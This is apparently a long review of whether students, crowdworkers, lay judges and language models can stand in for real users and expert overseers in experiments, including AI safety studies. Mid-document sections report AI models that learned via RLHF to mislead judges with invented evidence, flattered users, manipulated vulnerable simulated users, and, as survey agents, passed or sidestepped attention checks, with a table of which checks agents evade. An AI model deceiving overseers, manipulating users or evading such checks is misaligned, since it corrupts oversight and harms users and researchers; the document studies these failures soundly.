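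With Jonathan Alevy, they also studied information cascades. In these experiments, people choose one after another, each with a private clue and a view of the earlier choices. A cascade begins when people ignore their own clues and follow the others. Cascades were about equally common among traders and students, and the two groups earned similar amounts. The traders made slightly less use of the available information than probability theory recommends. Students behaved differently when the game involved losses instead of gains, but traders did not. Students could therefore have stood in for traders in a study of how often cascades occur, but not in a study of whether losses change them.

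Agreement in nine of 13 studies is encouraging, but 13 is a small number. Even if the studies were a random sample of all such comparisons, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 91%. Some of the studies were also tiny. One compared nine students with nine wool buyers, and a study that small can easily miss a real difference.

Fréchette's 2014 review covers a much wider range of participants, including children, elderly people, psychiatric patients and animals. Rats given a fixed number of lever presses each day consumed more of a drink when it took fewer presses to get the same amount, just as economic theory predicts that people will buy more of a good when its price falls. Across these groups, Fréchette found that the direction of an effect extremely rarely differed, while estimates of its size varied a good deal. One exception is a game in which players repeatedly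 choose how much to pay into a common fund. Adults and older children contribute less as the game goes on, but children under about 11 do not.

### A whole university, a national sample and Mechanical Turk

Most of these comparisons use the students who happened to sign up. Snowberg and Yariv (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, instead surveyed almost all of Caltech's undergraduates (90%, according to a summary by the American Economic Association), along with a representative sample of the United States and workers on Mechanical Turk. Participants' answers affected how much they earned.

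Students behaved differently from the other groups, but their behaviour provided bounds on how the others behaved. For example, if students give less money to strangers than any other group, researchers can treat the students' average as the least that other people are likely to give, though they won't know how much more others will give. Researchers can use such a bound only if they know which side of it the target population is on. They have some guidance for economic games, because representative samples tend to depart further from standard theory than students do. Nobody has established a similar rule for, say, how readily people trust a chatbot.

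Snowberg and Yariv found similar correlations between behaviours in all three samples, even though the samples were quite different. For example, 13% of the representative sample were 65 or older, compared with 1% of the Mechanical Turk workers, and 17% had incomes below $20,000, compared with 32% of the workers. This is good evidence that traits go together in much the same way across groups, but less direct evidence about treatment effects, which depend on how people respond when a researcher changes something.

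The study also bears on two of Levitt and List's objections, self-selection and scrutiny. Students who had taken part in laboratory experiments differed from other students on only a few attributes, and additional experiments found no sign that being observed changed behaviour. Both objections therefore look less serious, at least for students. The results are weaker evidence about people like the card dealers, who had a financial reason to behave differently when nobody was watching.

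### How noise shrinks an effect

The national sample and the Mechanical Turk workers gave noisier answers than the students. Other studies have found the same. In an experiment on risk that Fréchette describes, 16% to 18% of students made at least one choice inconsistent with standard models, compared with 35% of a representative sample. Professionals can also be noisier than students. Cason and Wu cite a study that measured attitudes to risk in three ways and found that farmers in Germany and Kazakhstan were less consistent than students.

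Noise alone can make a group look less responsive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning raises the share of people who check an AI system's answer from 40% to 70%. Now suppose that a fifth of responses are random, so that half of those count as checking whether or not there is a warning. The observed shares become 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 42% and 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66%. The effect has fallen from 30 points to 24, although people who pay attention respond to the warning exactly as before. In general, if a share q of responses is random,

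observed effect = (1 − q) × true effect

A researcher who found an effect of 30 points among students and 24 among crowdworkers might wrongly conclude that the warning works less well on crowdworkers, when the difference arose only because they answered more carelessly.

On a continuous scale, random errors that average zero leave the difference between two groups unchanged but increase the spread within each. A 5-point effect is half a standard deviation if the standard deviation is 10. If errors double the variance, the standard deviation rises to 14.1, the same effect is only 0.35 standard deviations, and the study needs twice as many participants to detect it.

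Noise in a moderator, by contrast, shrinks the apparent difference between groups. Suppose again that an aid helps novice judges by 10 points and trained judges by nothing. If the two groups are the same size and a short quiz misclassifies a fifth of each, the aid will appear to help "novice" judges by 8 points and "trained" ones by 2. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 6, and reweighting the sample to match a population of trained judges will overestimate the aid's benefit. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, repeated three classic experiments with the Caltech students and found that the results changed substantially once they allowed for errors like these. They also warn that researchers who control for a trait using a poor measure of it can mistake the trait's remaining influence for a new effect.

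Players' mistakes can also shift average results, and in generosity games they are easily confused with kindness. Purely selfish players would give nothing, so any mistake they make looks generous. Fréchette describes an experiment that changed the rules so that selfish players would do best by contributing a lot, and participants then contributed less than that amount. Mistakes may therefore explain some of the greater generosity found among non-students, because in every game of one large comparison, a smaller percentage of non-students than students understood the instructions.

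Asking the same question twice gives a self-consistency baseline, which helps to separate noise from a real difference in responsiveness. But the correction depends on whether everyone is careless some of the time or some people are careless all of the time. If everyone answers a yes-or-no question at random a fifth of the time and otherwise never changes their mind, their two answers will agree 82% of the time. If the same fifth of people always answer at random and the rest never change their minds, agreement will be 90%. Both patterns reduce the effect of the warning to 24 points.

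### Professional judgement

Professionals often differ from students because they bring habits from work into the experiment. The wool buyers made much less money than students in an auction that resembled their own market. Prices fell sharply during each session, and seven of the nine buyers later said they hadn't noticed. Lots in a real wool auction differ in quality, so buyers have learned not to read much into price changes within a day, but the lots in the experiment were identical.

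A realistic context can also prompt people to use skills that an abstract task does not. David Cooper and colleagues had Chinese students and textile industry managers play a game about production targets, in which firms can hide how productive they are to get an easier target. Some sessions used neutral terms, and others referred to "easy" and "tough" contracts and high-productivity firms. The realistic terms strongly affected managers who played the central planner and led managers who played firms to act more strategically. Students who played firms behaved the same with either wording. Cason and Wu cite a corruption experiment with Indonesian public servants by Vivi Alatas and colleagues (2009) as further evidence that professionals find it helpful when instructions let them draw on their experience.

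Students can sometimes acquire the relevant experience quickly. People tend to value an object more once they own it, but List found no sign of this tendency among people who traded sports cards or similar goods at least 11 times a month. Participants in another experiment lost the tendency after three rounds in which they had to trade or forfeit the object. Other skills seem tied to their original setting. Chess players depend on reasoning backwards from the end of a game, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether they do this better than students in simple economic games.

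Training and context can therefore both be moderators. Economists' games are designed to limit their influence, with short rules and no need for specialist knowledge. But a doctor who checks an AI system's diagnosis, or an engineer who reviews its code, can't do the task without that knowledge. The economic evidence gives some reason to expect that a bonus for finding errors would affect students and engineers in the same direction. It gives much less reason to expect this of an aid that explains the code, since the explanation might teach students something that engineers already know.

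A good way to find out is to use Cooper and colleagues' design and give students and engineers the same code to review, sometimes as an isolated extract and sometimes with the project's history and documentation. If the extra material changes how much the aid helps engineers but not how much it helps students, only a study of engineers who have that material will show what the aid does in practice.

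## When crowdworkers can speak for the users of a deployed system

Political scientists have tested crowdworkers more directly than economists have tested students. They repeated experiments on Mechanical Turk that had already been run on representative samples of Americans. Most were survey experiments, in which people give an opinion after reading a randomly assigned version of a question or text.

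Berinsky, Huber and Lenz (2012), in *Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research*, asked 329 crowdworkers whether the government spends too little on "welfare" or on "assistance to the poor", with each worker seeing only one wording. The share who said "too little" was 17% for "welfare" and 55% for "assistance to the poor". In the 2010 General Social Survey, the shares were 24% and 68%. The crowdworkers' shares were 7 and 13 points lower than in the survey, but the effect of the wording was fairly similar, at 38 points among crowdworkers and 44 in the survey.

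In another of their experiments, people chose between a programme that would certainly save some lives and a gamble. Describing the outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved cut support for the certain option from 74% to 38% among workers, and from 72% to 22% among students in the original study. Careless answers alone can't explain the smaller effect among workers, because they would also have pulled the 74% down towards 50%.

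Larger collections of experiments also show good agreement. *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments* (Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues, 2015) compared representative respondents, who cost almost $13 each, with crowdworkers, who cost about $0.40, in 20 experiments on subjects from mortgage foreclosures to smallpox vaccines. In 15 experiments, both samples led to the same conclusion about whether there was an effect and in which direction. In the other five, only one sample showed a statistically significant effect. The two samples never gave significant effects in opposite directions, though the effects differed significantly in size in four experiments. *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (Coppock, 2018) compared 40 effects from 12 studies and found a correlation of 0.85 between the crowdworkers' effects and the original ones.

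### Why the effects agree

A sample can differ greatly from the population and still give nearly the right average effect if the traits on which they differ have little influence on the size of the effect. Suppose 80% of workers are under 40, compared with 40% of the population, and a message moves younger people by 10 points and older people by 8. The average effect is 9.6 points among workers and 8.8 in the population. If the message didn't move older people at all, the averages would be 8 and 4 points, so the sample's effect would be twice the true one.

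The samples could also agree if effects vary a lot but depend on traits that are equally common among workers and everyone else. In *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) tried to distinguish between these explanations using 27 pairs of experiments. They estimated effects for 16 groups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party. The paper reports 101,745 survey responses, but according to a later *Errata*, this total counts some people several times and the analyses use 69,599 observations.

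The treatment effect for the same group differed significantly between the two samples in 59 of 393 comparisons, or 15%. Chance alone would produce about 20 such differences, so some are probably real. But within most experiments, the groups' effects were close to the overall average, and the groups that responded most in one sample were usually not the ones that responded most in the other. The most likely explanation is that most people responded to these treatments in much the same way.

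That finding covers short texts and stated opinions, and it may not extend to chatbots. Coppock cites a study by Yanna Krupnikov and Adam Levine that used treatments expected to affect groups differently, and there the correlation between workers and a national sample was only 0.41. The 27 pairs also provide no evidence about familiarity with AI, which is likely to matter more than age or party in a study of AI systems. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and about 63% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. Everyone in a survey experiment reads the same paragraph, but a chatbot's advice depends on what each person types, so differences between people also change the treatment they receive.

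The situation in which people take part can affect the results even when the people are suitable. Mullinix and colleagues also ran three experiments on five samples, including students, university staff and voters leaving polling stations. Only the voters gave different results, and they did so in two of the three experiments. In one of these, an emphasis on free speech made the other groups more willing to allow a racist organization's rally. The voters were already very tolerant without it, possibly because they had just exercised a political right.

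### Safety ratings and majority labels

The agreement in survey experiments is about effects, but a safety rating usually estimates a level, such as how many people would find an answer harmful. That level depends a good deal on who the raters are.

Most rating projects collect too few judgements of each answer to show which groups disagree. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to fix this, with more than 100 American raters for each of 350 chatbot conversations and a larger set of conversations rated by people in the United States and India. The ratings differ systematically with the raters' backgrounds. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of about 1,000 AI-generated images from 630 people, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity.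 Groups differed in how severe they thought the harm was, and the differences depended on the type of harm. These differences also didn't match those found in ratings of text, so a correction developed for one kind of content may fail on another.

Developers often replace such ratings with a majority label, which hides this disagreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of raters belong to a minority group and 90% of them call an answer unsafe, as do 15% of everyone else. Overall, 30% of raters call it unsafe, so the majority label is "safe". That label is wrong for 90% of the minority group, but someone who sees only the label can't tell. The label also depends partly on which raters are chosen. If three were drawn at random, their majority label would be "unsafe" about 22% of the time.

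Majority labels also distort training. If 70% of raters prefer one answer to another, a model trained on their individual choices should learn to predict a 70% preference. A model trained only on the majority choice learns to predict that nearly everyone prefers that answer. Keeping all the votes avoids this, but the developer still has to record who cast them, because a 70–30 split might mean that everyone is somewhat unsure or that two groups firmly disagree. Which group will use the product matters only in the second case.

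The public is sometimes the wrong population to ask. The ratings in Rastogi and colleagues' study differed substantially from those of experts trained to apply a safety policy. Developers should use trained raters to find out whether an answer breaks the policy, and ask people like their users to find out whether users will feel insulted.

### Approval as a training target

When developers train a model on ratings, the model can learn to exploit the raters' mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, with rewards meant to track what a human judge would approve. People then had three to ten minutes to judge each answer.

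Training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. Judges' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence, and wrote programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. These models were small and are now old, but the problem came from rewarding answers that look right after a few minutes of checking, which doesn't depend on model size.

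Real users' ratings may be no safer to rely on than crowdworkers' ratings, even though users have a real problem to solve and can find out later whether the answer worked. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. A trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

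In experiments for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that participants rated flattering answers as better, even though these answers made them less willing to repair a conflict with another person. Real users and crowdworkers share this weakness because both judge answers on the spot. Researchers who need to know whether advice was good have to check it against the facts or ask people again after they have acted on it.

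Average approval can also hide harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulation (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Simulated users can't show how often this happens in real products, but if it did happen, a panel of ordinary crowdworkers would see only the good behaviour.

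### Persuasion and paid attention

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and a better prompt made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalizing arguments and using larger models made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

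These comparisons between methods probably hold for many people outside the panel, because every method faced the same kind of participant. The size of the effect on a country's voters is much harder to infer. Participants were paid to take part in a political conversation, and most people who open a chatbot want something else. If only those who take part are affected,

effect on the public = share who take part × average effect on those people

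If a conversation moves participants' opinions by 10 points, but only 2% of the public would ever have it, it moves average public opinion by 0.2 points. The average effect may also be different for people who choose to have the conversation than for paid participants. People who choose it may already agree with the chatbot, which leaves less room to persuade them. Or they may trust it and talk to it for months, in which case a short paid session could understate the effect.

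Research on older media shows how much choice matters. *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), by Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson, describes experiments in which partisan news had less effect overall on viewers who could switch to entertainment than on viewers who had to watch the news. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. None of those campaigns used chatbots, but they had to compete for attention, as a political chatbot would.

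In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods. Ordinary methods are still much easier to scale up, since few people seek out a conversation with a campaign's chatbot.

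Direct field evidence on AI persuasion is scarce, partly because it is hard to collect ethically. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They reported in a draft that these comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. The forum's moderators and users objected strongly, and the researchers decided not to publish. The readers were unpaid, which is an advantage over a panel study, but people who ask to be persuaded are hardly typical of the public either.

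### People who are missing from paid panels

Some of the users safety researchers worry about most are rare or absent on crowdwork platforms. Minors are the clearest case, because the main platforms accept only adults. Yet *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Common Sense Media, 2025) found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. Reweighting adults' responses can't correct for the absence of minors if a product affects 14-year-olds differently from adults.

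People in crisis may have Prolific accounts, but few will answer surveys during the crisis. *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Even if these people joined studies as often as anyone else, a study with 1,000 participants would include one or two of them on average and have a 22% chance of including none.

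A panel study in which nobody comes to harm is weak evidence of safety. If none of 1,000 participants is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. For a product with 100 million users, that would be 300,000 people. This calculation also assumes that participants are as vulnerable as users.

Heavy users of companion chatbots are hard to replace because a study would need to reproduce their long attachment to a chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. That is long for an experiment, but very different from talking to a simulated partner for hours every evening over a year. Participants who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but because they chose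 how long to use it, the study can't show how much of this the chatbot caused.

Paid panels therefore can't support claims that a product is safe for children, handles suicidal users well or rarely causes dependence. Researchers need other evidence for those claims, such as records of real conversations, studies run with clinics or schools, and follow-up of people who already use the product heavily. The gaps matter much less for a claim that most adults understand a privacy notice or prefer one layout to another.

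### Experience and inattention

Crowdworkers have also done more studies than ordinary users. The 408 Prolific workers whose records Sehgal and colleagues examined had submitted 712,930 pieces of work in a little over three years, or about 1,750 each. Someone with that much practice may recognize a standard question, guess what a study is about, or know that a strange instruction is probably an attention check. This is a particular problem for studies of deception, because a worker whom researchers have often misled may be more suspicious of a chatbot than a customer would be.

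Inattention is common, but not obviously more common among crowdworkers than in other samples. In the two experiments where Mullinix and colleagues could compare the groups, Mechanical Turk workers were more likely than the representative sample to answer questions about the material correctly. That was a decade ago, and the choice of platform now seems to matter a lot. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents through 10 platforms. Companies that manage their own pool of participants supplied much better data than marketplaces that resell access to other companies' pools.

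The better data was also cheaper once the researchers discarded poor responses. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Bradley (2026) puts the cost of each good respondent at $8.26 from a directly managed panel and $74.43 from a marketplace. Bradley is the chief executive of Prolific, a directly managed panel that funded the study, so other researchers should check these figures before relying on them.

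### Answers written by AI

A crowdworker can now ask a chatbot for help with a study or have an AI agent complete all of it. Sehgal and colleagues measured chatbot use by matching 408 workers' ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records. More than two thirds of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of submissions. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

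The true rate could be higher or lower. All 408 participants were weekly ChatGPT users, which probably raises the estimate, but three quarters of those who donated their histories also used other AI services, and the researchers couldn't see that use. The rate also depends on the task. Workers used ChatGPT more in longer studies, and AI safety ratings often require people to read and compare long answers. Over half of the assisted submissions involved a subjective response, such as an attitude or an evaluation. If a worker asks ChatGPT which of two AI answers is better, a developer who pays for human preferences gets a model's output instead.

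AI help with a small share of responses usually does limited damage to a study's results. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which help with 10% of responses reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, as the formula for random answers predicts. But AI answers aren't random, and they can also exaggerate an effect. Sehgal and colleagues also cite a projection in which an effect grows by 2.3 percentage points when AI helps with 4.4% of responses.

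Fully automated participants may be a bigger problem, because one person could run many of them. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one from OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words. The program gave each simulated participant an age, an income and other traits, and recorded earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It also imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and typed answers one key at a time, with spelling mistakes.

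Westwood gave the program 20 standard attention checks, 300 times each, and it failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of the tasks meant to expose AI by being easy for a model but too hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution. It could often infer the purpose of an experiment, so it might produce the result the researcher hoped for. Between 10 and 52 AI participants would have been enough to change the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American presidential election.

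Westwood showed what an AI agent can do, but researchers disagree about how many take part in studies. Gordon and colleagues flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk but at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses were poor, and resembled the output of older scripted bots more than that of language models. By contrast, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) found that 6% to 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

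Both results have weaknesses. Gordon works for Prolific and used its detection tool. In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objected that outsiders can't test the tool because the company hasn't released it. Chen and colleagues' figures may include inattentive people, who are probably more common online than in a supervised room. On the best of their platforms, the in-person error rate alone would account for 2.4 of the 6 points. Agents still seem to be rare on the better platforms, but Mechanical Turk now seems a poor choice for most studies, despite its good record in the older replications.

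Agents are also getting cheaper. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents, three of which ran on a single desktop computer and cost nothing beyond electricity. Each agent completed the same survey 40 times. The researchers compared the results with answers from 3,242 people on Prolific and found that no single check caught all nine agents.

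### Which checks still work

Platforms have responded with their own checks. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* describes a tool from May 2025 that looks for AI-written text. In February 2026, the company added a check for automated behaviour across a whole study, and it refunds twice the cost of any response found to come from an agent. Prolific also verifies participants' identities, which makes it harder for one person to open many accounts but doesn't stop a verified worker from using AI.

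The text tool covers only open-ended questions, but half of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers. Payment rules don't deter people much either. Researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

| Check | What it catches | What gets past it |
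|---|---|---|
| Attention-check questions | Careless people and simple bots | Westwood's agent, in 99.8% of trials |
| Tasks too hard for most people | AI that attempts them | Westwood's agent, which declined 97.7% |
| Record of pasted text | Two of Rilla and colleagues' nine agents, every time | Agents that type, and people who retype a chatbot's answer |
| Hidden instructions in the web page | Five of the nine agents, every time, with the best-hidden version | Commercial agents that work from an image of the page |
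| Google's reCAPTCHA v3 | Two of the nine agents, every time | Most of the others, most of the time |
| Comparison of written answers with human ones | All nine agents, as groups | Possibly many individual answers |

Rilla and colleagues found that written answers separated agents from people best, but they compared averages, which can differ clearly even when no one could tell whether an agent or a person wrote a particular answer. The comparison also requires genuine human answers to the same question, which a researcher with a new survey may not have.

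Video attention checks are also promising. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that a team led by Can Celebi found that 98% of Prolific participants passed one, compared with only 17% of agents. If 1% of a sample were agents, the check would reduce their share to about 0.2%. Like every figure here, the agents' pass rate will date quickly, since newer models handle video better.

Since different agents fail different checks, a researcher should combine several checks and repeat them on current agents before each large study. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) suggests recruiting widely for a short first study and inviting back only those who gave good data. This should also reduce AI assistance, because a few workers account for most of it. When Sehgal and colleagues excluded the 5% of workers who used it most, the share of assisted submissions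 fell from 1% to 0.4%.

Strict screening makes crowdworkers less like a product's real users, who skim, misread warnings and stop halfway through. A study that keeps only careful participants may measure the effect of a warning more precisely, but it will overestimate how many users read the warning. Researchers can reduce this bias by screening people on a separate task beforehand, reporting results with and without those who failed, and never excluding someone for ignoring the feature being tested.

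## When lay judges or language models can stand in for expert overseers

Crowdworkers can usually tell whether a chatbot's reply is rude, but not whether a proof is sound or a long program contains a hidden back door. Specialists will have much the same problem once AI systems know more about a subject than they do. Research on scalable oversight looks for reliable ways to supervise such systems. Specialists in that position are hard to study, because if nobody can check the system's work, nobody can tell whether the overseer judged it correctly. Researchers therefore choose tasks with known answers and give them to judges who know less than the system, usually laypeople or a weaker language model.

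### How researchers build the gap

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed the sandwiching experiments described earlier, in which non-experts try to get expert-quality work out of a model. The main example is medical advice. The language model GPT-3 had been trained on far more medical writing than any layperson has read, but it tended to write what someone on a web forum might have written next. People without medical training would have to get the model to use its medical knowledge without help from doctors.

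This design requires experts who know more than the model. Cotra expects that methods that work in several subjects and for overseers of varying ability will probably keep working when the model becomes better than the best human. If the model is only slightly better, this prediction relies on what Al-Ubaydli and List call local generalizability. If the model is much better, the prediction relies on global generalizability, and the methods could fail if they depend on something that lay overseers of weak models have but expert overseers of strong models lack.

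A lay judge who has knowledge the model lacks, or who outperforms it, can't stand in for an overseer who knows less than the model does. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* had ten contractors answer hard multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help, and used an answer key in place of experts. Five contractors lacked knowledge, because their exam questions came from many school and professional subjects. The other five lacked time, because they had five minutes for each question about a 5,000-word story. The results leave out one person from each group because they scored so well unaided (84% and 89%).

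The remaining participants got 57% of the exam questions right on their own, as did the model when asked directly, but together they got 75%. On the stories, people scored 49%, the model 59% and the two together 77%. Better prompts raised the model's own scores to 66% and 67%, still well below the joint scores.

People could have reached that exam score without spotting a single mistake by the model. With four options per question, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%. Suppose that person keeps the answers they know and accepts the model's answer to everything else. If the model is right on 57% of those questions, the joint score is

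0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

The calculation assumes that people know exactly which of their answers are right, so it doesn't describe exactly what happened. But *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model on an exam question were less likely to answer it correctly. That fits a strategy of answering the questions they knew and deferring on the rest. On the stories, the same calculation gives only 72%, and participants did better than that, probably because they could ask the model for a quotation and look it up.

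An overseer who relies on this strategy contributes less as the model learns more, and nothing once the model knows everything the overseer does.

### Deferring to a system that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments in which participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. In the first, 192 Prolific workers questioned GPT-3.5 about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each worker got four questions, and the model's initial answer was right on exactly three. The workers finished with 71% correct, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every initial answer.

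An overall score like this is a poor measure of how well people catch mistakes. The workers reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had started out wrong, or 38%. To score 71% overall, they must also have rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. Only 40 of the 72 cases, or 21% of the 192, were real catches, in which people drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, and in the other 12 the worker slipped, already knew the answer, looked it up elsewhere or learned nothing useful.

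To address the usual complaints about crowdworkers, the second experiment used 106 freelancers who had done well on a smaller version of the task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They averaged 74%, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. A list of points to check, also written by GPT-4, didn't help, and people who reported experience in medicine or law did no better than the rest. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

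Automation bias (the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right) and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs) can both contribute to this. A study will understate both biases if participants know its model is wrong half the time, because they have no reason to trust it. Real overseers, by contrast, will mostly supervise systems that are usually right.

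In the first experiment, workers who read arguments for both answers before the conversation did better on questions where the model was wrong, though not overall.

### Debate with a hidden text

In debate, two copies of a language model argue for different answers over a fixed number of rounds, and a judge decides which is right. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge can question a single model that argues for an assigned answer. That answer is correct half the time.

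In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models argued about science-fiction stories that the judges never saw. Judges got a question, two possible answers and the arguments, and a program marked which quotations really came from the story. Hiding the story guarantees that any judge lacks the necessary information, but it doesn't reproduce a gap in reasoning ability, which may matter more in future.

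| Judge | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A researcher who had tested only the model would have ranked the three conditions correctly. Debate also improved on the question alone by 28 points for both the model and people. But the model scored lower than people in all three conditions, and debate's advantage over consultancy was 22 points for the model, compared with 10 for people.

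The people in this study weren't ordinary crowdworkers either. Khan and colleagues recruited and trained 30 judges, then kept the 21 who agreed best with the others and gave the best explanations. Those 21 worked on the test questions over four weeks. A company might select overseers in a similar way, but we shouldn't expect 88% from unscreened workers on Prolific.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models instead of people as judges. That let them cover nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with roughly five million model calls. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone on tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but it helped little or not at all on the other tasks.

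When debate doesn't help model judges, the weakness could be in debate or in using models as stand-ins for people. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly. They call for human studies as a comparison. Without such studies, a null result from model judges is weak evidence that debate won't help people.

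Later work with model judges suggests that debate may help when the model criticizing an answer is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checks the critic's claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, and both conditions held in all three. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly repeated what the critic had said.

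Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to measure in people. If human overseers check a critic's claims and the model judges don't, results from the models can't show how the critic would affect the humans' judgments.

### People and models on the same debates

Two more recent studies had people and models judge the same kind of debate, and their results seem to conflict on which are better judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19. They screened 650 Prolific workers to find 34 who held mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds. Both could cite reference sources, and the judge could question either side.

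Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. GPT-4o scored 69.8% as a judge of the debates. The researchers then gave it personas with the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of the human judges. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when it had these personas and the debaters knew them. Rahman and colleagues conclude that such judges could supervise AI systems more reliably than people.

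Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each pair. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the subject. Each read only one debate, so none could carry over lessons from an earlier one.

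The table shows the share of correct answers before and after debate. In the last column, half of the model judges received a true general belief in their prompts and half received a false one, to imitate the human group.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% → 58% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 52% → 53% |
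| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |

The human gain from debate was statistically significant, while consultancy produced no gain. But people's accuracy after debate was still only slightly above chance. The percentages imply that 92 people took part in this condition, so their true accuracy after debate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 68%.

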